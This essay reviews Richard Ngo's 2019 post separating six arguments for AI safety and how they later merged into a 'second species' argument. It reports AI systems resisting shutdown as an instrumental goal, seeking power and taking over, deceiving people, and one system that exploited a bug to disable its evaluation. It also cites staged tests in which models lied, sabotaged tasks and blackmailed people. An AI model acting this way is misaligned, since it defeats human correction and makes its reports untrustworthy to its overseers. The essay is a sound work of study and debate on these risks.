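# Richard Ngo's "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety" (2019)

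## What the post set out to do

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* is a blog post by Richard Ngo, published on 21 January 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing about risks from AI appeared. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems, especially future ones more capable than people, from doing great harm. Ngo identified six separate arguments for making this work a priority, explained each in a few paragraphs, and asked what it means for a field to have so many. Two days later he reposted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's time and money.

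Ngo was then a research engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet of short biographies, he worked mainly on reward modelling from human preferences. In that method, people judge an AI system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward in the system's training. He had also analysed approaches to AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the comments under the post, he called himself a newcomer with a limited view of how the field had developed.

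### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. In 2019 it returned to Puerto Rico to look further ahead, at AI with the full breadth of human ability. A technical workshop opened on the evening of 2 January, followed by a broader conference that ran until 7 January (Gronlund 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*). The guests included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, along with economists, philosophers, legal researchers from the Chinese company Tencent and a champion poker player.

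The participants agreed on little. The organisers had surveyed them beforehand and built panels around the questions that divided them most: whether we should build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, and who or what should be in control. These questions concern what kind of future to aim for, and people who share the same fears can answer them differently. The workshop included a debate closer to Ngo's theme, on whether future systems will pursue a single long-term goal.

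David Krueger, a researcher at the Montreal institute Mila, summarised the workshop for the wider audience. The slides (Krueger, 2019) included a warning that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can be dangerous because of the instrumental goals it may produce. They also included a claim from Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute that people want AI to perform services, and that nobody needs to build a general agent to provide them. A listener who accepted Drexler's claim would have much less reason to worry about an AI's instrumental goals, but might still worry about AI for a quite different reason.

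Ngo had come across several of these lines of thought before and had taken them for aspects of one idea. In Puerto Rico, he was struck by how much the attendees' reasons differed. He did not report how many people he had talked to or who had given which reason, and the organisers released talks and slides only with the speakers' approval, so the observation is one attendee's impression, not a survey. This matters less because most of the post is about the arguments themselves, which readers can check without knowing who held them.

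### The concepts behind the arguments

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. A chess engine is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can't do other work such as accounting. An AGI could learn chess, do accounting and write letters. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Its lead over people in scientific research and persuasion, for example, would be like a pocket calculator's lead in multiplication.

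An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Suppose a company wants a system that recommends videos people will be glad to have watched, but trains it on how long they keep watching. The system may become very good at keeping tired people awake late at night, which isn't what the company wanted.

The video system is also a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers drill their pupils in past papers, and marks rise faster than learning does. Mild attention to exam results probably improves teaching, and the measure fails only under pressure. People who think about superintelligence worry about Goodhart's law because a superintelligence could apply more pressure than any school.

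A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that uses such a function to choose what to do. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

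EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to them, staying dry with one is worth 8, and getting soaked is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 whether or not it rains, so an expected utility maximiser takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so a maximiser leaves it. A maximiser doesn't settle for an option that is good enough. It prefers any action with a higher expected utility, including actions that the person who wrote the utility function never thought of.

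An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any final goal. Saving money, for example, helps both a student who wants to become a surgeon and one who wants to sail round the world. For an AI, the usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI cannot finish any task once it is switched off, so it could have a reason to resist shutdown even without a built-in wish to survive.

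The last term is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be if the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one, and Ngo includes something like it among the possible results of misusing AI.

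### Six arguments and a test for telling them apart

Ngo called the six arguments distinct, meaning that a person can believe any one without believing any of the others. The table states each argument in one sentence, using his headings and order.

| | Argument | In one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximisers are dangerous | A superintelligent AGI will behave like an expected utility maximiser, nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values, and so the AGI will quickly seize control and build a future with very little in it that people care about. |
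| 2 | The target loading problem | Nobody knows how to build a superintelligent agent that tries to do what people want, and a perfect description of what they want would not solve this. |
| 3 | The prosaic alignment problem | AIs that companies build without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence will come to dominate the economy, competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them, and humans will eventually be unable to follow or correct their decisions. |
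| 4 | The human safety problem | No human with absolute power would reliably produce a good long-term future, so an AI that faithfully carries out even a very kind person's values is not enough. |
| 5 | Misuse and vulnerabilities | An AGI that always does its best to carry out our intentions could still bring catastrophe, because people might use it to make weapons or entrench a tyranny, and because software has bugs and hackers exploit them. |
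| 6 | Argument from large impacts | AGI will change the world so much that learning to steer the change could be very valuable, either because it will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution (the weak version) or because it will leave humans as only the second most intelligent species on the planet (the strong version). |

The list runs roughly from the most specific and actionable argument to the most general. Wei Dai, whose essays were the main inspiration for the human safety problem, questioned this order in the comments because that problem seemed more general than misuse, but granted that this was arguable. In the post, Ngo called the categories rather subjective, said that they overlapped a good deal, and presented each argument in his own interpretation without necessarily endorsing it. He also wrote that most of the six arguments either came from the one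 about maximisers or built on it.

The test sets a fairly low bar, since arguments pass if someone could accept one and reject the rest without self-contradiction. Two arguments can pass and still share a premise, in which case one discovery could damage both. For example, David Rooke, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that all six arguments treated AGI as an independent agent, and pointed to Drexler's alternative, in which advanced AI takes the form of a comprehensive set of services. Ngo was sceptical of Drexler's framework, but thought that if it was accurate, it would heavily weaken the arguments about maximisers and target loading, somewhat weaken the one about prosaic alignment, and leave the others much as they were. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who had argued in the workshop's debate on long-term goals, also thought that the arguments about human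 safety, misuse and large impacts would survive.

Separating the arguments is useful because it makes it easy to see that people could still use obedient AI services to build weapons. Somebody who had grouped all the arguments under "AI might turn against us" could be convinced by Drexler and conclude that there was nothing left to worry about.

The argument from large impacts, however, fits the test badly. A person can expect AGI to transform the world while having no opinion about maximisers, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe that a superintelligent maximiser will take over the world and yet deny that AGI will have a very large impact on it. The argument looks more like a general worry, of which the other five are more detailed versions, than a separate sixth argument.

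Separating the arguments also had a practical purpose, because different arguments call for different work. A researcher worried about target loading will study how training shapes what a system tries to do, while one worried about misuse may care more about who gets access to it. Ngo wanted researchers to state which problem their agendas addressed and what assumptions those agendas needed to succeed. He also asked for more descriptions of how people might deploy AGI and what could go wrong in each case. His main conclusion was that the field needed to clarify and debate its basic ideas, preferably in writing that anyone could read.

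### First reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for promotion to the site's wider readership. Habryka, the moderator who announced this, thought the classification useful both as a reference in conversation and as a guide for people finding their way around the field, but wished that Ngo had linked to more of the earlier writing on similar topics. Ngo replied that he couldn't think of any obvious omissions, except perhaps sections of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Habryka then suggested some, including earlier attempts to classify the risks. The criticism was fair, because the post set out to classify but didn't show how Ngo's categories compared with anyone else's.

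On the Effective Altruism Forum, Aaron Gertler praised Ngo for summarising many views without trying to persuade anyone, and for naming people who seemed to disagree, which might get them talking to one another. Other commenters were already debating what the large number of arguments implied.

Shah (2019) also summarised the post in the highlights of *Alignment Newsletter #43* on 29 January, directly after an item on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. Shah saw large impacts as the overarching problem and found all the other arguments fairly compelling. Of these, Shah was probably most worried about target loading and a suitably reformulated version of the argument about maximisers.

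Shah's summary suggests that the arguments were less distinct than a numbered list makes them look. Ngo's human safety problem is about how power and very long stretches of time affect human values. Shah paraphrased it as the claim that a good future depends on solving hard philosophical problems that humans cannot yet solve. That is a different worry, and Dai, who had been pressing it for years, commented under the post that it was missing from the list. Shah knew the subject well and had given Ngo feedback on the post, so he probably conflated the two arguments because they are so similar, not because he read carelessly.

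Ngo later lost confidence in the scheme and added a note at the top of the LessWrong version withdrawing much of it. He merged maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the strong version of large impacts into a single "second species" argument, and no longer really considered human safety an AI safety problem.

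## The arguments about AI with the wrong goals

In the four arguments that Ngo later merged, AIs end up in charge of the future while pursuing goals people never meant to give them.

### Maximisers

Ngo described the argument about maximisers as the main thesis of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, when they founded the field. It has four steps:

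1. A superintelligent AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility, because doing otherwise is irrational.
2. Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values.
3. An AI that optimises hard for any other function will seize control, since control helps with almost any goal, and will build a future containing little that people value.
4. People won't get a chance to correct it, because an AI past human level will improve very quickly and then stop anyone from modifying it or shutting it down.

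The usual argument for the first step is that an inconsistent agent is easy to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. Starting with juice, it pays for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again, and ends up with the drink it started with, three pence poorer. An agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules avoids such losses, and theorists have proved that it will behave as if it had a utility function.

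An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), illustrates the second and third steps. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living human tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its medical trials.

Ngo noted that Shah and Drexler had disputed the relevance of expected utility. Shah argued that the theorem rules out too little. A robot that only twitches, for example, is maximising a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly those twitches, so knowing that an AI maximises some utility function doesn't tell us that it will try to take over anything. Shah suggested instead asking whether an AI is goal-directed. Drexler, as before, doubted that people needed to build a general agent at all. The argument also fits poorly with how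 engineers now make AI, because deep learning systems have no explicit utility function, as *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out. Engineers train them to reduce a loss function, which measures error, but a trained system needn't have reducing that error as its goal.

The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the fourth step. Christiano expected any AI that could improve itself very fast to have slightly worse predecessors that improved themselves more slowly. If so, people will probably see milder misbehaviour first. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ngo told Filan that he also expected a noticeable ramp-up. But he thought it could easily be over before governments reacted, since people had taken months or years to change their thinking about the coronavirus. So gradual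 progress would weaken the argument only if people acted on the warnings.

The debate has since moved from utility functions to power. Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that disaster follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that a wide range of AIs would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

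The best-known formal work on this question is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

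Suppose the reward in each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one situation forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two situations will pick the better one, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three situations, the average is 3/4. An agent with more options has more power, and being switched off leaves only one, so staying on is better under most reward functions.

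Thorstad accepts the proof but says it tells us little about what any particular AI will do, because nobody picks an AI's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her. He also proposes replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By Turner's counting method, most agents would go there. So either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

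That is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against Ngo's version of the argument, which depends on people failing to specify the right values, not on values being random. Thorstad has other values that stop him from robbing banks. Whether an AI would have such values depends on how well people can instil them, which the next argument covers.

### The target loading problem

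Ngo's second argument is that if somebody wrote down exactly what people want, nobody would know, even in theory, how to make an agent that tries to do it. Developers can reward a neural network on only a finite number of examples, and many different goals fit those examples. In a new situation, the network may follow a goal that no human would have thought of. If people build a superintelligence before solving this problem, its goals will not be the ones they intended.

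Ngo's main example was evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who want friendship, sex and good food, and who use contraception.

Other researchers were already discussing a similar problem, the "inner optimiser problem". They worried that training might produce a network containing an optimiser, a process that searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might be the wrong one. Ngo thought target loading was more general and kept the main point, while avoiding the difficult question of what counts as an optimiser. His version only requires that we can predict the system by treating it as if it had goals, as people do when they say a chess program wants to protect its queen. He credited Nate Soares with explaining the distinction to him.

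Ngo later called this problem inner misalignment, meaning that the training objective is right but the system learns a different goal. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to seek the keys themselves, and when the researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which had learned to harvest wood where trees were abundant, chopped so fast in new surroundings that it destroyed the forest. In outer misalignment, the training objective itself is wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

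Thorstad replies that these are very simple systems, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean, and it counts against the crudest stories about machines that take instructions too literally. But target loading is a problem about what a system tries to do, and a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. Humans, for example, understand that evolution selected them for spreading their genes, but most of them don't care about doing that.

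More capable systems still exploit faulty measures. In 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said was 100 times faster than existing tools at a kind of programming for graphics chips. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recounts that the AI had exploited a bug and disabled the evaluation. This is closer to outer misalignment, and it did no harm. Researchers have also caught models lying, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that many of the worst cases come from staged tests, in which experimenters gave the models conflicting instructions or threatened to shut them down. These tests show that training doesn't reliably prevent this behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, or whether a system has a lasting goal behind it.

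### The prosaic alignment problem

Ngo took one argument that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI progress from a blog post by Christiano, who doubted that such a jump would happen. In this scenario, companies build AGI by extending existing methods, without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. Around the time these AIs reach human level, they become the world's dominant economic actors. They control the most important corporations, earn most of the money and gain so much political influence that people can no longer agree on limits to their use. Any company or country that slows down to align its AI more carefully loses out to those that don't. Eventually the AIs' decisions become too complex for humans to understand or give feedback on, and nobody can correct the differences between their values and ours.

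Ngo thought that having many AIs and many people made alignment harder. Even if each AI faithfully served someone, the AIs might conflict because those people wanted different things. He also speculated about a problem with telling an AI to do what humans would want if it didn't manipulate them. If a second AI would manipulate them anyway, what they would want is no longer a guide to what they really want.

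AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an objection to this kind of story. People already use software that is far better than they are at many decisions, and they don't seem to have lost control. They could track which AIs are trustworthy and make them compete for customers, much as they do with companies. This works where customers can judge the results. A driver can tell whether the satnav got her home, but she would find it much harder to judge a thirty-year plan for running an economy, especially if the only people or machines able to explain it had helped write it.

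The idea received a much fuller treatment in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, who had summarised the Puerto Rico workshop. They argue that humans could lose control through steady improvements in AI, without any coordinated grab for power. The economy, the state and culture now depend on human participation, which helps to keep them in line with human interests, as *Human empowerment in an AI society* explains. That dependence weakens as machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had been trying to make a similar point for some time, welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

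In Ngo's version of the argument, the harm comes from AIs whose values differ from ours. Kulveit and colleagues go further, since their claim is meant to hold even if people solve the alignment problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed their coauthor David Duvenaud for the 80,000 Hours podcast, called this slightly counterintuitive. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubted it, asking why people would end up disempowered if everyone had an AI that represented their interests and they kept control of their property and power. The answer depends on whether people would in fact get such AIs, and on whether competition would leave those AIs much room to protect them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, part of the prosaic argument is about institutions rather than the AIs' goals.

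### The second most intelligent species

The strong version of the argument from large impacts is the simplest of the four. Humans control the world as much as they do because of their intelligence, and AGI will make them the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans should therefore expect AIs to control their future unless there is a reliable and feasible way to prevent it. Ngo wrote that nobody had found one.

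The argument leaves open how the AIs will take control and what they will want. Filan pressed Ngo on this, asking how frightened people should be of a fairly normal economy in which everybody pays half their income to AI overlords. Ngo answered that they should be about as frightened as gorillas would have been if told that humans were going to take over the world. Humans might have turned out to be kind to gorillas, but the gorillas would have had no strong reason to expect it.

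### How four arguments became one

A commenter on the 2019 post couldn't see the difference between target loading and prosaic alignment, and thought the prosaic problem arises only because nobody has solved target loading. Ngo replied that outer misalignment could also cause the prosaic problem. But he agreed that the two were different types of thing, and said this was partly why he no longer thought the post disentangled the arguments satisfactorily. He then added the note at the top of the post.

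The commenter was right. Target loading is an unsolved technical problem, while prosaic alignment describes what might happen if people fail to solve such problems. They are cause and consequence, so listing them as rival reasons for concern was misleading. The other two arguments belong to the same chain, since the argument about maximisers gives a reason why an AI might want power, and the comparison with other species gives a reason to think it could get it.

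Ngo assembled the chain in *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words that he published in September 2020. He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but was dissatisfied with them: the early work didn't fit modern machine learning well, and the recent work was scattered and brief. He called the combined case the "second species" argument. Its claim is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

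1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In this version, Ngo replaced expected utility with the argument that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that the resulting goals will sometimes grow in scope when a system meets new situations. He also wanted people to see a training objective as a tool for shaping what a system wants and how it thinks, rather than as a description of the desired goal. This helps to explain how a system might acquire the wrong goal. If gathering resources leads to reward throughout training, and the intended objective is much more complicated, a system may learn to want resources for their own sake.

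In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked the four premises by how confident he was in each, assuming the ones before it in the argument. He was most confident that people would build superintelligence, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He gave no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the probabilities are 90% for superintelligence, 60% for agents with large-scale goals, 70% for misaligned goals and 80% for gaining control. The chance that all four premises hold is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30%. Raising the chance that the AIs are such agents to 90% would raise the total to about 45%. Drexler and Shah had challenged this premise, the one Ngo was least confident in, in 2019. He conceded that he might have relied too much on treating AIs like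 people, but saw no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

AI Impacts lists three objections to the comparison between species:

- Human dominance may come from culture, the ability to store and pass on knowledge, and not from the intelligence of individuals. This is probably the best of the three, because it suggests that an AI a little cleverer than any single person might not dominate anybody. Ngo partly anticipated it, however. People can copy an AI cheaply once they have trained it, and he expected copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter a great deal on the way to superintelligence.
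- Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and haven't obviously dominated them. This refutes any general law that the cleverer species rules. Ngo's report doesn't need such a law, since he wrote more narrowly that AIs will become better than us at the kinds of task by which humans keep control. Elephants have no comparable advantage over beetles.
- Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. This is a reason to doubt that AIs would kill everyone. But the second species argument is about losing control, and the colonies did lose it, often for generations. They also won it back from other human beings, whose abilities were much like their own.

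In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales raises a related difficulty about the final premise. He asks under what conditions AIs' gaining power would leave humans without it. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes several senses of disempowerment and argues that many could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Filan's world of 50% taxes might be one such case.

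When Ngo merged the arguments, he counted prosaic alignment as a facet of the second species argument. But his 2020 report put a very similar scenario of Christiano's, "going out with a whimper", outside that argument, among harmful structural changes to society. Ngo would give such worries little credence until someone had investigated them in depth. *Gradual Disempowerment* attempts this, so that part of his judgement now needs revisiting.

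### Ngo's later views

Ngo kept the second species argument but continued to change its parts. In a 2022 conversation with Filan, he used "aligned" to mean roughly obedient and "misaligned" to mean roughly power-seeking. He said that about half of his worry about existential risk from AI concerned alignment, a quarter governance failures related to alignment, and a quarter misuse or conflicts set off by technological change.

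By then Ngo also agreed with Yudkowsky more than their published debates suggested. Both thought that an obedient AI has to work out intermediate steps towards whatever people ask for, and that as AIs become very capable planners, it is increasingly unnatural for them never to treat people as one of those steps. They differed over systems slightly or even noticeably better than humans. Ngo hoped that AIs would surpass us at useful work such as mathematics and alignment research before they surpassed us at seeking power, because evolution had shaped humans for expanding and fighting far more than for proving theorems.

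The same year, he and his coauthors restated the case for machine learning researchers in *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*. They argued that AGIs trained like the most capable models of the day could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire goals that carried over beyond their training, and pursue those goals by seeking power. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, later accepted the paper version.

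Ngo and Bales then wrote a chapter, "Deceit and Power", for Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective, and they worry that a system with such a goal would have reason to hide it. Thorstad, who co-edited the book, objects that this definition is far too broad, since it includes an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which nobody need fear. He is right that the definition alone can't support the argument. Ngo and Bales also need to show that some wrong goals would be strong and broad enough to make taking control worthwhile, and the experiments with keys and trees don't show that.

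After leaving OpenAI and publishing a book of short stories in December 2025, Ngo discussed his views with the physicist Steve Hsu in *Dreamers and Doomers*. He called the probability of doom an ill-defined quantity. He also rejected Hsu's description of AI catastrophe as a tail risk, because it seemed to him to assume that life will carry on as normal unless something unusual happens. He expects superintelligence to change the world enormously in any case. He said that biological humans won't be in charge forever, and hoped that upgraded humans would be among their successors.

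Ngo now thinks of an intelligent agent as a collection of subagents with different goals, which form alliances and come into conflict. This differs greatly from the maximiser he described in 2019, which has a single utility function. He hopes the newer view will explain, among other things, why training a model towards one set of values can make it easier to bring out the opposite set.

Ngo also still thinks it matters which danger people have in mind. Some safety advocates talk about bioweapons because the public can easily grasp the risk. But the best protection against terrorists may be to concentrate power, and he pointed out that this could make it easier for an AI to take over.

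## The arguments that hold even if AI does what people intend

Even if every AGI faithfully did what its users wanted, Ngo's arguments about human safety and misuse would still apply, as would the weak version of his argument from large impacts.

### The human safety problem

Dai claims that nobody could safely hold absolute power. The ordinary version of the argument, as Ngo presents it, is that power corrupts, and that much of people's morality is tied to how they want to look to others. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest by nature, or she may want her customers to come back. An absolute ruler doesn't need anyone's good opinion, so only the first reason could keep her honest.

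Ngo thought there was a stronger version of the argument. In everyday life it makes sense to treat people as mostly rational agents who pursue their values. This description breaks down in extreme cases, such as powerfully addictive stimuli or bizarre moral predicaments, which suggests that human values are somewhat incoherent. Dai compares this to the way machine learning systems can work well on data like their training data but fail badly on anything else. In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no settled intuitions about whether she may switch it off, whether she may do so if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or whether it matters if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving the game on to be safe could also be a mistake, because the resources it uses might do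 more good elsewhere.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can notice that a case is strange and stop to reason about it. Dai agreed that this often protects people from one another, but doubted that it would protect them from a much more capable persuader.

Ngo's main example was running his own brain for a billion years. He thought this would very likely lead to value drift, meaning that his values would change in ways his original self wouldn't endorse. Yet a good future seems to require a person, or a succession of people, to keep coherent and broadly acceptable values for an astronomically long time. He wrote "broadly acceptable" because he didn't know how much change people should be willing to accept. But some values are clearly unacceptable, such as wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible, and he wasn't confident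 that humanity would avoid drifting into them.

A commenter replied that the brain needn't run continuously. It could keep a master copy of itself in storage, run for 30 days, and then be replaced by a fresh copy. A billion years would take about 12 billion of these runs, and no copy would be more than a month older than the master copy.

This is a good answer to drift within a single mind, but a ruler also needs memory, so each copy would depend on notes from earlier copies. Over 12 billion rounds of note-taking, a policy could go badly wrong even if the mind reading the notes never changed. The scheme also prevents the ruler from learning anything about morality that takes more than a month to learn. And it doesn't help with strange situations, where the commenter agreed that even the wisest groups might choose badly after holding absolute power for only a short time. If each shift carried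 a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous decision, we should expect about 12 such decisions over 12 billion shifts.

One alternative is to trust a group instead of one person. Ngo granted that a committee would probably be less erratic than an individual. If nine people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is a third of one person's. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all nine share, and people living through the same strange events may well drift in the same direction. Larger committees also run into the well-known problems of democracy. Ngo thought democracy a decent system but doubted that it would last for thousands of years. He also cited an argument by Alex Zhu that keeping a civilisation's values coherent is much the same problem as keeping a person's coherent, because both consist of parts whose goals often differ.

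AGI makes the problem worse by giving people more power, but Ngo thought it might help if people used it to reduce drift. For example, an AI could warn its user that her views had changed after months of flattery, and remind her what she used to think. He also thought people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable.

### Philosophical difficulty

Ngo's list left out an argument about hard philosophical questions, which Dai soon developed into a separate post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). A kind ruler whose values never drifted could still get such questions wrong. For example, if she didn't know which minds can suffer, she might accidentally cause suffering across a galaxy.

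Dai knew of five ways this could go right:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before humans colonise space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
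5. AIs stay corrigible, meaning that they let their users correct them, and enough of those users care about getting philosophy right.

Dai thought that human weakness, competition and the difficulty of coordinating made it hard to follow any of these routes safely. A worldwide pause, for example, needs nearly everyone to agree. Corrigible AIs help only if users keep their values while other people use AI to try to change them.

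One commenter dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list covered only the routes people had come up with so far, but that finding every plausible approach difficult is evidence that a problem is hard. Another commenter asked whether people could answer the questions well enough for a pretty good future without fully resolving them. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it.

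Shah was more hopeful than Dai about corrigible AI, and in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* they debated whether it could help with the philosophy. Shah expected that it could, so there was less need to solve metaphilosophy first. Dai expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because companies would invest in the abilities that customers pay for. A corrigible AI would also have to ask its user many questions, and in a fast-moving world those questions might corrupt the user's values. Shah suggested that the AI hold back the risky questions until it and its user had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. That seems sensible if there is time, but there may not be if the user's competitors press ahead.

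### Is human safety an AI problem?

Ngo gave no reason when he noted that he no longer counted human safety as an AI safety problem, but Shah had said that philosophical difficulty seemed to be a question about humans more than about AI. This label change is reasonable, since power corrupted kings long before computers existed. But AGI could make the old problem far more serious by letting someone rule for a million years or without human helpers, which no king could do.

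Others still defend the claim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it is plausible that nobody can be trusted with the power that would come from controlling an AGI. Dai's 2025 list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes the threat that unfamiliar situations pose to human values. It also includes the possibility that power will reveal people's true nature rather than corrupt it, and that this nature will be dismaying.

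In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, also from 2025, Dai explains why such problems deserve more work. A problem is legible if leaders can easily see it, and they probably won't release a system until someone has solved it. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems leaders don't notice, so it is better to work on those. The argument depends on leaders delaying release until the problems they understand are solved. If competition makes them release the system anyway, solving a legible problem makes the system safer without reducing the time left for other problems.

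Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Ngo's doubts about committees are a reason not to rely on institutions alone, but his doubts are about existing institutions, and nobody has yet tried to design one with AGI's help.

### Misuse and vulnerabilities

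Ngo's fifth argument needs no billion-year timescale. It has four strands, and some of them concern accidents, not misuse.

**Weapons research.** An AI that surpasses humans at science could invent destructive weapons much faster than we can. Ngo thought people might be irrational or malicious enough to use them even if this led to extinction, especially if the weapons came before better international coordination. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to show that some people do want an apocalypse. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits and, according to a historian Nielsen quotes, enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

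Evidence that AI already helps with biological attacks is mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which groups planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither study found a significant difference between the plans. They also cite company reports from 2025 suggesting that newer models are more useful, so the earlier results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. People still need laboratory skill and equipment, which gives governments something to control. Nielsen regards institutional defences, such as screening orders for genetic material, as the best reply to these fears, but doubts that they will keep up if AI improves very quickly. Safeguards inside the model may not help much either. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful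 with pandemic agents.

Ngo included accidents here, since people might invent something that destroys them through carelessness or bad luck. Nielsen's example of mirror bacteria fits well. These are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise them. Researchers were working towards them out of curiosity until many of those researchers published a warning and stopped. They noticed the danger in time, but an AI that shortened decades of such work to months would leave people much less time to notice it.

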